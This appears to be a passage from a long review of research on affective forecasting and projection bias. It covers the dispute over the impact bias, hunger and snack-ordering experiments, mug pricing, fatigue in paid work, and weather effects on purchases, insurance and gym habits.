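| Question about actual feelings | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| General, immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

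If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.80 means the average forecast was more extreme than about 79% of later reports. A g near zero means the average forecast was about right, although individual forecasts may still have been too high or too low.

The 0.37 is the hardest figure in the table to interpret. It comes from only seven studies, five of which found overestimates between 0.58 and 0.80, while the other two found underestimates. Because these results differ so much, their average is a poor guide to what the next study would find. The interval just includes zero, which is not evidence that people forecast these feelings accurately.

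### The reply and the rejoinder

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected that the meta-analysis left out many contradictory studies, classified studies badly, combined conditions meant to have opposite effects and miscoded some of the results. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered each objection in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013).

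The objection about combined conditions matters most for the average of 0.37. Some experiments include a condition meant to reduce the bias, such as Wilson's diary, and counting these conditions lowers the average. When Wilson and Gilbert removed them, the average rose to 0.53 and was clearly above zero. Levine and colleagues replied that significance is unstable with seven studies, and that their main finding held after the change, with people still overestimating most when researchers asked a general question after a delay.

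Wilson and Gilbert also recalculated the result for immediate questions about the event and got 0.50 instead of about zero, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. In one disputed study, on students' spring holidays, they treated the holiday as a good event when students predicted pleasant feelings and as a bad event when they predicted unpleasant ones. Under that coding, a student who expects both more delight and more irritation than she feels has made two errors in the same direction, whereas her errors cancel out if the holiday counts only as a good event. Levine and colleagues objected that Wilson and Gilbert used this coding for no other study.

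The two sides also disagreed about what "immediately" means. In one of the 1998 studies, students read a newspaper story about a child's death, answered two short questions about the writing and then reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought these students must still have had the story in mind. Levine and colleagues had classified the report as delayed and ran a new experiment to defend that decision. Forecasters who read a summary predicted distress of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the full story reported 4.33 if asked at once, 3.41 after the questions about the writing and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video.

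This supports the classification, because even a short distraction greatly reduced people's distress. The forecasts were close only to the distress people felt while absorbed in the story, and would have been far off two minutes later. Even the immediate reports were somewhat lower than the forecasts, though not significantly.

The staged job rejection is harder for Levine and colleagues to explain. The women had predicted a drop of two points, but just after reading their rejection letters they reported a drop of only about half a point. The meta-analysis counts this as a delayed report, although Gilbert's team described it as immediate. The other items on the questionnaire may have distracted the women a little, but it is hard to believe that they had stopped thinking about the letter.

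There is strong evidence that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. The exam study, which used clearer wording, still found this overestimate, at least for disappointing grades, and both sides accept that it occurs. But many earlier studies probably exaggerated its size, because participants misunderstood the question. It is unsettled whether people also overestimate what they will feel while thinking about the event. The election and exam studies found no such overestimate on average, but other experiments did. Answers to questions about the event can also mislead, since a McCain supporter who says he is unhappy about Obama's election may be reporting his politics rather than his feelings. Levine and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking people what emotion they felt at that moment.

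Results from more recent studies are still mixed. In some two dozen comparisons published from about 2019 to 2023, most of those that examined unpleasant feelings found that people overestimated them. For pleasant feelings, about as many found underestimates as overestimates. Aitken and colleagues found in 2021 that runners overestimated how nervous and frustrated a race would make them but underestimated how confident and proud they would feel. The results may differ partly because some researchers ask about a single emotion and others combine several into one score.

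Which forecast matters to the office worker depends on what she is choosing. She will be paying attention to a chocolate bar while she eats it, so the relevant forecast is how she will feel about the bar. If she wants a promotion because she expects it to make her whole life happier, she is relying on a forecast of her overall happiness, which is the kind people tend to get wrong.

### Misjudged size, correct order

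A forecast can be useful even if it exaggerates. In 2012, Mathieu and Gosling distinguished *absolute accuracy*, how close a forecast is to the later report, from *relative accuracy*, whether higher forecasts go with higher reports. In their meta-analysis, people's forecasts had poor absolute accuracy but better relative accuracy. Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.28 across 16 studies. This is a modest correlation, since 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

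Relative accuracy seems more important for choice, because a person can misjudge how much she will enjoy each option and still know which is better. The office worker did this when her bias was weak enough for her to order the apple.

The correlation of 0.28 is only indirect evidence for this ability. Such correlations usually compare different people facing the same event, and show whether those who expect to be happier than others turn out to be. The office worker needs to compare different outcomes for herself. People could each rank their own options perfectly even if predicted and later feelings were uncorrelated across people, for example because they use the scale differently.

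A correlation can also overstate how well people predict their feelings. In the 2008 election study, predicted and actual feelings about Obama's victory correlated at 0.89. Much of this must come from combining two groups who wanted opposite results, since anyone could have guessed that Obama's supporters would be happier than McCain's. In the exam study, where most students had the same kind of disappointment, the correlation was 0.31. The average forecast was nearly perfect, so students who expected to feel worse about their grades than they did must have balanced those who expected to feel better.

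*Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, concludes that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. But many choices are between two good things, and people can misjudge which will feel better. The review describes students about to be randomly assigned university housing. They expected the buildings' physical features, which varied a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social features, which varied less. When asked directly, the same students said that social life mattered more. A student who chose a room for its physical features could easily pick the worse one.

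### Another person's report

If people simulate events badly, they might do better to ask someone who has already been through them. Gilbert and three colleagues tested this in 2009 with speed dates. Before a five-minute date, some women saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, on students' reactions to a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. In both experiments, people wrongly believed that information about the event would help them more.

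Unlike a prediction made from a profile, the other woman's rating reflects what happened on an actual date. It is a useful guide only if the two people are similar enough. The participants were students at the same university reacting to short social encounters, and only about 25 of them took part in the dating experiment. Tastes in snacks or careers may vary more. An average over many people would be a safer guide than one stranger's opinion, but it would still mislead someone with unusual tastes.

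The finding is encouraging for an assistant with access to many such reports, but the office worker may reject a prediction that is better than hers if she trusts her own imagination more than other people's experience. The assistant would also need to know what those people had reported, because ratings collected while they ate the chocolate could not show how they felt an hour later.

### Choices that people can reverse

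In a 2002 paper, Gilbert and Jane Ebert tested whether being able to change a decision affects how much people like what they chose. Students in a photography course each chose one of two of their own prints to keep. Some had to decide for good, and others could swap the print for several days afterwards. The students who could swap ended up liking their prints less. Others who forecast their feelings did not expect the option to make any difference, and when the researchers let people choose, most wanted to be able to change their minds.

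Gilbert and Ebert explain this result by proposing that people make the best of a decision once it is final, but do so less when they can still change it. The Happier Lives Institute describes a similar result among patients with an ostomy, a surgical opening that diverts waste from the bowel. Those whose operation was reversible were less satisfied with life than those for whom it was permanent. However, doctors don't assign these operations at random, and people waiting for more surgery may be less satisfied for other reasons. The photography experiment is better evidence about the cause, but it measured how much people liked a picture, which matters much less than satisfaction with life.

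This complicates the proposal to let the office worker change her snack order on the day. The option would protect her from a forecast she made while hungry, but it might also make her a little less pleased with whatever she gets. The chance to swap is probably worth that loss if the apple is worth 5 to her after lunch and the bar only 2, but it may not be if she would like both about equally.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong choice

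Consumers who overestimate the pleasure of a new car might do better to spend the money on something else, as Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out. But comparing forecasts with later reports doesn't show whether they would, because it doesn't measure how much happiness the alternatives would have added. Suppose a buyer expects a car to add 3 points to her happiness, and it adds 1. She was still right to buy it if the best alternative would have added half a point, but not if a series of holidays would have added 2. Her own forecast for the holidays wouldn't be enough to show this, because she might have overestimated them just as badly.

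To show that a forecast led to a bad choice, researchers need to know what else the person could have chosen, how she expected to feel about it, and how she would have felt. Studies usually follow only the outcome that occurred. They also usually measure only feelings, though a professor may want tenure for the freedom to pursue her research even if it leaves her no happier.

In most of these studies, the participants had little control over the outcome. A committee decided on tenure, Texas voters chose the governor, and the football fans were only spectators. A more accurate forecast might have spared them some worry but would not have changed the result. The professors could decide how hard to work for tenure, though, and an exaggerated fear of being refused may have pushed some of them to work harder than tenure was worth. To find out, Gilbert's team would have needed to know what the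 professors gave up for tenure.

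## Experiments that vary the chooser's hunger, craving, arousal or fatigue

An office worker's hunger at half past four on a Tuesday has no bearing on what she will want to eat after lunch the following Tuesday. If hungry people still order different snacks for that later time than people who have just eaten, their present hunger must be affecting the order. An experimenter can detect this without knowing how much anyone will enjoy the snacks, which avoids most of the problems of comparing forecasts with later reports. Participants don't mistake a question about snacks for one about their life in general, and differences in how they use a happiness scale don't matter.

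The inference holds only if people who choose in one state otherwise resemble those who choose in the other, and if the present state carries no information about the future one. A smoker who craves a cigarette now has some reason to expect the same craving next week, so her forecast could reasonably vary with her craving even if she had no bias. Hunger is a convenient state to study because it follows mealtimes, and most people know whether they will have had lunch by a given hour.

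### Snacks ordered a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen took orders from 200 employees for a free snack to be delivered a week later. They approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told them which of those two times the snack would arrive, which gave four groups of 50. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and *borrelnoten*, a popular salty snack. When the snack was due, the experimenters came back and let people take whatever they liked, without mentioning the earlier order. The last column below follows from the paper's figures on who changed their minds.

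| When ordering | When eating | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the orders of people whose hunger was the same when ordering and when eating as their true preferences. On that reading, 78% of people want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26% when full, a gap of 52 points. Of the hungry people ordering for after lunch, 42% chose an unhealthy snack, 16 points more than the expected 26%, so they projected 16/52 of the gap, or 0.31. Of the full people ordering for a hungry afternoon, 56% chose one, 22 points fewer than the expected 78%, so they projected 22/52, or 0.42.

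Groups of 50 are small for this calculation. Each of the two differences has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the 16-point difference could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger when Read and van Leeuwen pool the two comparisons (p < 0.004). They found no sign that the empathy gap is wider in one direction than the other, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate asymmetry. The paper's table of changes also lists 22 unhealthy orders among hungry people choosing for after lunch, although 42% of 50 is 21, and that one extra person would raise the projected share from 0.31 to 0.35.

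Hunger could also change what a person orders without distorting her forecast of appetite. Researchers at the University of Dundee found that people would normally wait 35 days to double a reward but only 3 days when hungry, according to Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach*. If hunger makes a person care less about distant consequences, she may give less weight to her health and order the chocolate even though she knows how little appetite she will have for it. Read and van Leeuwen also varied hunger by time of day, and people at half past four may be tired or bored as well as hungry.

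### What people took on the day

All four groups took more unhealthy snacks than they had ordered. Projection bias cannot explain this for people who were equally hungry, or equally full, at both times, because their appetite when ordering matched their appetite later. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the change to present bias. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is but will impose restraint only on their future selves.

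Read and van Leeuwen tested for projection bias by comparing one set of advance orders with another. Both sets were for a snack a week away, so the pull of immediate pleasure affected neither. Comparing the orders with what people later took would have mixed that pull with projection bias.

Everyone in this experiment who ordered an unhealthy snack while hungry, for a time when they would be full, also took an unhealthy snack on the day. None of them switched to fruit like the office worker, who ordered a bar while hungry and wanted an apple after lunch. An assistant that corrected for hunger by replacing their chocolate with apples would have gone against what all of them wanted on the day. Across all four groups, only about 5 of the 101 people who had ordered something unhealthy switched to fruit, while about 70 of the 99 who had ordered fruit switched to something unhealthy. The bias is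 visible only as a difference between groups.

The earlier order also seems to have influenced the later choice. Among people who were full when the snack arrived, 82% of those who had ordered while hungry chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 70% of those who had ordered while full. Many felt that they should take their original choice, although the experimenters had told them they were free to change. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this pattern only after the fact and suggest studying it further, but if it is real, asking people to predict what they will want in a week slightly changes what they want then.

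### From shares of choices to α

The figures 0.31 and 0.42 are only a rough guide to α, because α is a weight on how much a person values something, and a choice shows only which of two things she values more. If everyone valued the snacks as the office worker did in the earlier example, the share of people ordering bars would jump from 0% to 100% as α passed 0.375, so the share would show only whether α was above or below 0.375.

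Real people differ in how strongly they prefer the unhealthy snack, which smooths out the jump. Suppose these preferences follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group. The average preference is then 0.77 standard deviations above the point of indifference in the group that was hungry both times, and 0.64 below it in the group that was full both times. The averages for the two mixed groups are 0.20 below and 0.15 above. The projected shares come to 0.31 and 0.44, almost the same as before, but only because of the assumed curve.

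The choice of benchmark matters more. If what people took on the day shows their true preferences, full people want an unhealthy snack at least 70% of the time. Projection bias predicts that hungry people ordering for after lunch will choose one too often, but they did so only 42% of the time, so no α between 0 and 1 fits. The estimates make sense only if present bias is set aside, as Loewenstein and colleagues do by using advance orders to measure both predicted and true preferences.

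### Coffee mugs

A price measures a preference more precisely than a choice between two snacks does. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) used prices to study the endowment effect in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*. In one experiment, 19 of 43 Cornell economics students received a university travel mug and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. The other 24 stated the highest price they would pay for one. Each student also guessed the other group's average price, and half of the students could earn $2 for a guess within 50 cents of the actual average.

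Owners asked for $6.37 on average and guessed that buyers would pay $3.93. Buyers would pay $1.85 and guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. The actual asking and buying prices differed by $4.52. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay by 46% of that difference, and buyers underestimated what owners would ask for by 44% of it. In an earlier run with 61 students, the corresponding figures were 36% and 35%.

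The bonus did not reliably improve the guesses. Asking for the guess before the student's own price did not reliably help either, which suggests that students were not simply adjusting a number they had just written down. Some students in the earlier run had learned about the endowment effect in a lecture that described a nearly identical mug experiment, but they guessed no better than students who had not. Van Boven and colleagues are cautious about this result because they did not check what the students remembered.

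These students were predicting other people's prices, so their errors may not all come from projection. Someone who knows nothing about strangers except her own valuation can reasonably use it as evidence about theirs. *Overestimating others' willingness to pay* (Frederick, 2012) documents a general tendency to overestimate what other people will pay, and argues that it contributes to empathy gaps of this kind. That tendency could explain the owners' guesses, but not why some buyers underestimated what owners would ask. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, Didem Kurt and J. Jeffrey Inman found that mug owners misjudged other owners' prices and buyers misjudged other buyers' prices. The difference between owning a mug and not owning one cannot explain those errors.

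Van Boven and colleagues looked for a link between people's errors about others and their errors about themselves. They had students act as buyer's agents, who could spend up to $10 on someone else's mug and keep the change. Eleven of these agents first imagined owning a mug and said they would sell it for $5.45 on average, while actual owners wanted $7.38. Agents who named a higher selling price also tended to offer the owner more (a correlation of 0.74).

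Another experiment tested whether this link was causal by giving some agents a mug of their own. Ownership raised the average price they imagined asking from $5.06 to $5.91 and their average offer from $5.36 to $6.24. The errors cost agents money. In the first experiment with agents, owners accepted only 19% of offers, and agents earned an average of 75 cents. If all of them had offered $6.50, they would have earned an average of $2.15.

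George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler tested people's predictions about themselves in 1995. They showed students a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and name a selling price, then gave them the mug and asked again. The second price was significantly higher. Each student was predicting their own behaviour a short time ahead, so the error could not have come from misjudging strangers.

### Curiosity, pain, arousal and craving

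The theory of hot-cold empathy gaps is mainly about strong drives, and hunger before a free snack is a mild one. The evidence on stronger states is harder to interpret. Read and van Leeuwen point out that the earlier experiments by Loewenstein and his co-workers compared people in a hot state with people in a cold one, both predicting for the same hot occasion. The equivalent in the snack study would be to have only the 78% and 56% figures. The 22-point difference would show that a gap exists, but without a group choosing for a time when they will be full, it would not show whether the gap is most of the effect of hunger or a small part of it.

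In one experiment on curiosity, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz, either before they attempted the quiz or afterwards, when they had become curious. Those who chose beforehand were much more likely to take the chocolate. They may have underestimated how curious they would become, as Loewenstein's account implies. But they also had not seen the questions, so they could not know how interesting the quiz would be.

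In a study of pain by Read and Loewenstein, people who had never held their hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Here too, inexperience could explain the error without any projection of present comfort. The snack study is more convincing on this point because office workers have been hungry and full thousands of times.

Loewenstein, Daniel Nagin and Raymond Paternoster reported in 1997 that male undergraduates underestimated the effect of sexual arousal on their behaviour. However, the students only predicted how sexually forceful they would be in hypothetical situations. A difference between aroused and unaroused students shows that arousal changes what men say they would do, but not which group is right. The unaroused men may have underestimated the force of arousal, or the aroused men may have overestimated how far they would act on it. The snack study,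 by contrast, compared people's orders with what they took a week later.

Drug craving would be an important case, since people decide to start, quit or resume a drug partly by predicting how strongly they will want it. Gary Badger and colleagues studied how people value current and future opioids in a 2007 paper, which Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, list among the studies showing that people project their present tastes onto their own future. However, craving is harder to test cleanly than hunger, because a person's craving today is some evidence of her craving next week. An experimenter therefore has to vary craving within the same people, or at random, before attributing its influence to bias.

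Thirst can affect how people judge a situation unlike their own. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch describe an experiment in which Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people to imagine being one of three hikers stranded overnight in the woods, and to say whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant. People who had just exercised hard for at least 20 minutes were more likely to say thirst. The result fits projection bias, but the participants never experienced the situation they imagined, so the experiment cannot show how large the error was.

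### Paid work

Fatigue is useful in experiments because researchers can control how much work people do before they choose, and can pay them for the work they agree to do. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many dull transcription tasks they would do at various wages, both immediately and on several later dates.

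Augenblick and Rabin separated present bias from projection bias by changing one thing at a time. To measure present bias, they compared the number of tasks people wanted to do today with the number they wanted to do on a later date. People wanted to do 10–12% fewer today, which corresponds to a β of 0.83. β is the weight people give to anything that is not immediate, and a β of 1 would mean no present bias. To measure projection bias, they compared choices made just before a bout of work with those made just after. People wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when they had just finished working.

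Augenblick and Rabin also asked participants to predict how much work they would later choose to do immediately, and estimated that people understood at most 24% of their own present bias. Suppose someone wants to do 100 tasks on a future date, but will want to do only 89 when it comes. If she fully understood her present bias, she would predict 89. If she understood at most 24% of it, she would predict about 97 or more. Underestimating present bias is different from failing to foresee fatigue, but an employer who was promised 97 tasks and received 89 could not tell which had caused the shortfall.

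Comparing workers' plans before and after work shows that tiredness affects the plans, but doesn't show which plan is better. If the future session begins when the worker is fresh, the answer she gave when rested may be closer to what she wants at the start, and the answer she gave when tired may be closer to what she wants at the end.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch tested predictions more directly in an online experiment they first described in *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* (2021). In each round, workers counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid, which took about 75 seconds. After 5 of 20 compulsory rounds, 298 workers predicted how many extra rounds they would be willing to do for $3 once they had finished all 20. They predicted 22.1 on average, 30% more than the 17.0 they were willing to do after finishing.

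Part of this error may come from inexperience, since the workers had not yet done 20 rounds and may not have known how tedious they would become. But the workers also had a reason to be consistent, because they earned a bonus if their later choice was within 5 rounds of their prediction. Even so, 93 of them missed the bonus by overestimating, and only 23 by underestimating.

Results from another group make the 30% gap between prediction and choice look less secure. This group did the same 20 rounds without predicting anything, and was willing to do about 20.4 more. The forecast of 22.1 is only 8% above that, a difference well within chance. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch mention that making a prediction seems to have reduced people's effort, but say their experiment was not suited to explaining why. If predicting did reduce effort, much of the gap comes from being asked to predict, and the small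 remainder could come from projection bias, inexperience or chance.

Their stronger evidence concerns predictions about other people. While fresh, participants guessed accurately, on average, how much work other fresh workers would do. After more rounds had tired them, they guessed again about the same fresh workers and lowered their estimates by 19%. The number of guesses close enough to earn money fell by about a quarter. Participants had more experience of the task by then, so a lack of information cannot explain why their guesses got worse. This result is hard to explain without projection, though it doesn't directly measure how well people predict their own preferences.

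### Plans for long projects

People who misjudge how tired they will become can still do the right amount of work. Kaufmann (2022), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, models a person who works on a long task and underestimates how much more unpleasant it will become. If each hour of work achieves less than the hour before, the model implies that she stops at the right time. She plans too much in the morning and cuts the plan back as she tires, but at each point she only has to decide whether the next hour is worth doing, and she knows how tired she is. She does too much only if she commits in advance.

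Projects that pay off only on completion are different, because projection bias can lead someone to start one and then abandon it. Suppose a report has ten parts, which take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of effort, and finishing it is worth 37 units to the writer. The whole report takes 55 units, so she should not start. With an α of 0.5, she predicts the effort for each part by averaging its true effort with that of the part in front of her. She therefore expects the whole report to take 32.5 units, and starts. After one part, she expects the rest to take 36 units, still below 37. After two parts, she expects the rest to take 38 and gives up, having wasted 3 units of effort. A writer with a stronger bias might have finished the report at a loss.

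Kaufmann also registered an experiment in the AEA RCT Registry to measure projection bias in effort more cleanly. Everyone would do the same total amount of work over two sessions, half of them with the heavy session first and half with it second, and then decide about a third session. Both groups would know the task equally well by then, but people who had just done the heavy session would be more tired, so any difference in what they agree to would come from fatigue rather than learning.

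More recent effort experiments have concentrated on present bias. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to estimate both present bias and people's awareness of it, reported in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days ahead or when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of a choice was certain. If this holds generally, experiments in which a choice may never take effect understate present bias. That matters for estimates of projection bias that come from comparing people's plans with what they then do.

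### Laboratory estimates compared

| Experiment | What people were predicting | Share of the difference they projected |
|---|---|---|
| Snacks, Read and van Leeuwen | Their own choice in a week | 0.31 and 0.42 |
| Mugs, Van Boven and colleagues | Other people's prices | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Mugs, Loewenstein and Adler | Their own selling price | About 0.31 |
| Transcription, Augenblick and Rabin | Their own willingness to work | 0.27 to 0.53 |
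| Counting symbols, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch | Other people's willingness to work | 0.23 to 0.41 |

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, who are also the source of the figures for Loewenstein and Adler and for transcription, see an emerging consensus on the size of the bias. All the estimates lie well between 0 and 1, which supports the claim that people allow for a change of state but not by enough. The agreement on size is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates do not all measure the same thing. The estimate for counting symbols is 0.23 on the assumption that every extra round is equally unpleasant, but 0.41 if the unpleasantness grows in proportion to the work already done.

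The table omits the 30% error in workers' predictions about themselves because it is a percentage of what they later chose, not a share of the difference between fresh and tired choices. To convert it, we need to know how many rounds fresh workers would have done for $3. They were willing to do about 21 for $2. Under the same two assumptions about unpleasantness, they would have done about 32 or 26 for $3, which makes the projected share 0.34 or 0.56.

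The remaining uncertainty about α is large enough to leave open whether the office worker orders the wrong snack. She does if her α is above 0.375, and the range for transcription, the most direct laboratory estimate of people's errors about their own later choices, includes values on both sides of that threshold. Even with exact values for how much she likes each snack in each state, an assistant would need an estimate of her own α for snacks to tell whether her order was a mistake.

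## Evidence from purchases, returns and enrolments

A winter coat lasts for years, so the temperature on the evening someone orders it should barely affect its value to them. If people order more coats on cold evenings and later return more of those coats, they may have wrongly expected a passing taste to last. Economists have looked for this pattern in sales records, where people spend their own money on things they expect to keep. They can't make buyers hungry or tired as an experimenter can, but unusually cold weather for the time of year is a fair substitute because buyers don't control it.

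Sales figures alone are weak evidence of projection bias. Someone might sensibly order a coat on a cold evening because she can wear it next week, or because she has just discovered that the zip on her old one is broken. Neither reason would make her more likely to return the new coat, so returns are a better test than sales.

### Cold-weather clothing

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, applied this test to catalogue orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that the probability of a return rose by 3.95% if the temperature on the order date was 30°F (about 17°C) lower.

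Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that the prediction concerns items delivered in weather of the same temperature. Cold days tend to follow cold days, and buyers are happier to receive a coat in cold weather. Unless the analysis adjusts for the weather on arrival, it could hide the effect of the weather when the coat was ordered.

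The result counts against several explanations of why people buy coats in the cold that don't involve projection bias. A customer who is replacing a broken coat, or who wants to wear the new one at once, should be more likely than usual to keep it. Learning about the product after it arrives is also unlikely to explain the result. Many coats must be returned because customers try them on and find they don't fit, but a coat ordered on a cold day is no more likely to be the wrong size.

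A change in who orders is harder to rule out. A cold snap might attract people who rarely buy outdoor clothing and choose it badly. They would return more of it even if they forecast their tastes perfectly. Comparing the same household's orders on colder and warmer days would separate this effect from projection bias.

The effect is small. If customers normally return 15 coats in every 100, a 3.95% rise brings that to about 15.6, or one extra return for every 170 orders. But returns capture only regret that is strong enough to make a customer send the coat back. Others who wish they had not ordered one may keep it anyway.

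For the same reason, the 3.95% is not an estimate of α. Estimating α requires knowing how much cold weather raises the value of a coat, how much trouble a return is, and how many customers were close to changing their minds. Conlin and colleagues therefore also fitted a structural model, a set of equations describing customers' decisions, to estimate α, the strength of the bias. An estimate from such a model depends on its equations as well as on the returns.

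### Cars, swimming pools and cinema tickets

In a 2015 paper on car sales, Meghan Busse, Devin Pope, Jaren Pope and Jorge Silva-Risso found that people buy more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel drives in bad weather. A clear sky raised convertible sales about as much as a 16-degree rise in temperature did, according to *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the paper. The researchers ruled out the possibility that people who had already decided on a convertible were just waiting for a sunny day to buy it.

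They also found that people traded in their convertibles much sooner if they had bought them during a warm spell. Like the returned coats, these early trade-ins suggest that buyers had misjudged how much they would want the product later. Someone who had always wanted a convertible and went to the dealer because the sun was out would have no reason to get rid of it early.

An earlier version of the work also covered other features whose value depends on the weather. *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), a news article about that version, reported that sales of black vehicles, which heat up in the sun, fell by 5.6% when the weather went from overcast to clear. It also reported that a swimming pool can add $1,600 more to the price of a house in summer than in winter. The pool is weaker evidence than the black cars because part of the $1,600 may be reasonable, since a family that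 moves in during June can swim straight away instead of waiting half a year, as it would after a December move.

Advance tickets avoid this problem because the date of use is fixed. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* examined sales for an outdoor cinema whose customers could consult reliable weather forecasts. The weather at the time of purchase still strongly influenced their purchases, although it made no difference to the evening they were paying for. Ordinary rational explanations could not fully account for this effect.

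Ticket buyers may also make a different error by expecting today's sunshine to last until the film. A forecast beside the "buy" button might be enough to correct that mistake about the weather, but projection bias, a mistake about how much they will enjoy sitting outside in it, would remain.

### Health insurance on polluted days

A single day of smog barely changes anyone's lifetime risk of illness, so it is a poor reason to buy health insurance. Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the air*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a day's air pollution led to 7.2% more insurance contracts that day.

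Buyers could then cancel free of charge during a cooling-off period. When pollution during this period was one standard deviation lower than on the day of the order, the probability of cancellation rose by 4.0%. Chang and colleagues conclude that neither the purchases nor the cancellations fit rational choice theory.

Other research on pollution and insurance in China suggests that people may learn something from smog about their need for insurance. CUHK Business School's *Does air pollution prompt people to purchase insurance* describes a study of nearly 260 cities between 2012 and 2016. The study concluded that households do not necessarily buy too much insurance when pollution is high, because media coverage reminds them of a real need. *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, by Chen, Yuan and Zhang, examined the gradual introduction of a Chinese programme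 that published pollution readings in real time. It found that higher pollution made people significantly more likely to buy private health insurance once the readings were public. Publishing the readings should not have had this effect if people were responding only to coughing and grey skies.

The cancellations are hard to explain if smog taught households that they needed insurance, because they would still need it after the air cleared. People would have to learn about the danger from a bad day and unlearn it from a good one, which would mean giving far too much weight to single days. Smog more plausibly acts as a reminder that fades, but then households are acting on whatever happens to be on their minds, which is also an error. Both accounts may be right about different buyers, since most people who bought on a smoggy day could have had a real need while a few reacted to the smog.

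### Mood, attention and projection

Mood alone cannot explain how the weather affects sales. Good weather makes people cheerful, and cheerful people may spend more, which can explain why a dealer sells more cars on a sunny day. Mood does not explain why he sells fewer black cars, or why four-wheel drives sell better in bad weather. People also buy more air conditioners on hot days and fewer dryers on hot, windy ones, while the weather has no effect on sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather.

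*Salience*, the tendency of some features to stand out and attract attention, is much harder to exclude. A buyer on a sunny day may think about the folding roof and overlook the small boot. She doesn't mispredict how her tastes will change, because she doesn't think about them changing. But she may also regret the car by November, as a buyer with projection bias would, so early trade-ins are not evidence for one explanation over the other. Busse and her colleagues accept this, and attribute their results to "projection bias or salience".

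One way to distinguish salience from projection bias would be to compare days that are unusually warm for the season with equally warm days that are typical. A 20°C day stands out in March but not in July, so salience should have a stronger effect in March. In the simplest version of the α model, the effect should be the same in both months, because it depends on how much the buyer would enjoy an open roof at that moment, and a 20°C day is equally pleasant in either month.

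The extra air conditioners that people search for and buy in hot weather tend to be less energy-efficient. But someone who overestimates how much she will want cool air all summer should also expect to run the air conditioner for longer, which makes an efficient one more attractive. People also search less intensively for an air conditioner when it is hot. This pattern looks more like narrow attention than projection bias, although shoppers may be in a hurry on hot days, and the heat may bring in buyers who can't afford an efficient model.

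The distinction affects what would help, since a buyer who has merely forgotten about the boot needs only someone to mention it.

### Gym attendance

Habits change a person's tastes over weeks or months, and an experiment on gym attendance seemed to show that people hardly foresee this. For *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) recruited students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not exercise regularly at a gym. Their final sample had 111 people. Everyone received $25 for a first visit, and a randomly chosen group of 54 could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks.

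After the payments stopped, the paid group went to the gym 0.188 more times a week than the control group, which roughly doubled average attendance. Acland and Levy interpreted the increase as a habit. It had largely disappeared after the winter break.

To test whether people foresaw the habit, Acland and Levy asked them just before and just after the paid month to predict their attendance in five later weeks. Both groups lowered their predictions over that month. If the paid group had foreseen the habit, its predictions would have included it from the start and should have fallen by as much as the control group's. For weeks without any payment, they fell by 0.421 visits a week less, which suggests that the paid group recognized the habit only after it had formed.

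In an earlier working paper, Acland and Levy used this result to estimate α. They estimated that the habit raised the value of a visit by $2.60, while people had predicted an increase of only $0.16. The predicted share is 0.16/2.60, or about 0.06, which makes α 0.94. That is far above the laboratory estimates and would mean that people expect almost no change.

The estimate probably provides no evidence about projection bias. März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that the finding that a habit formed relied on misreported statistics, and that the correct estimates do not confirm it. If no habit formed, people were right not to predict one. Even the published increase of 0.188 was barely significant at the usual threshold, with a standard error of 0.095.

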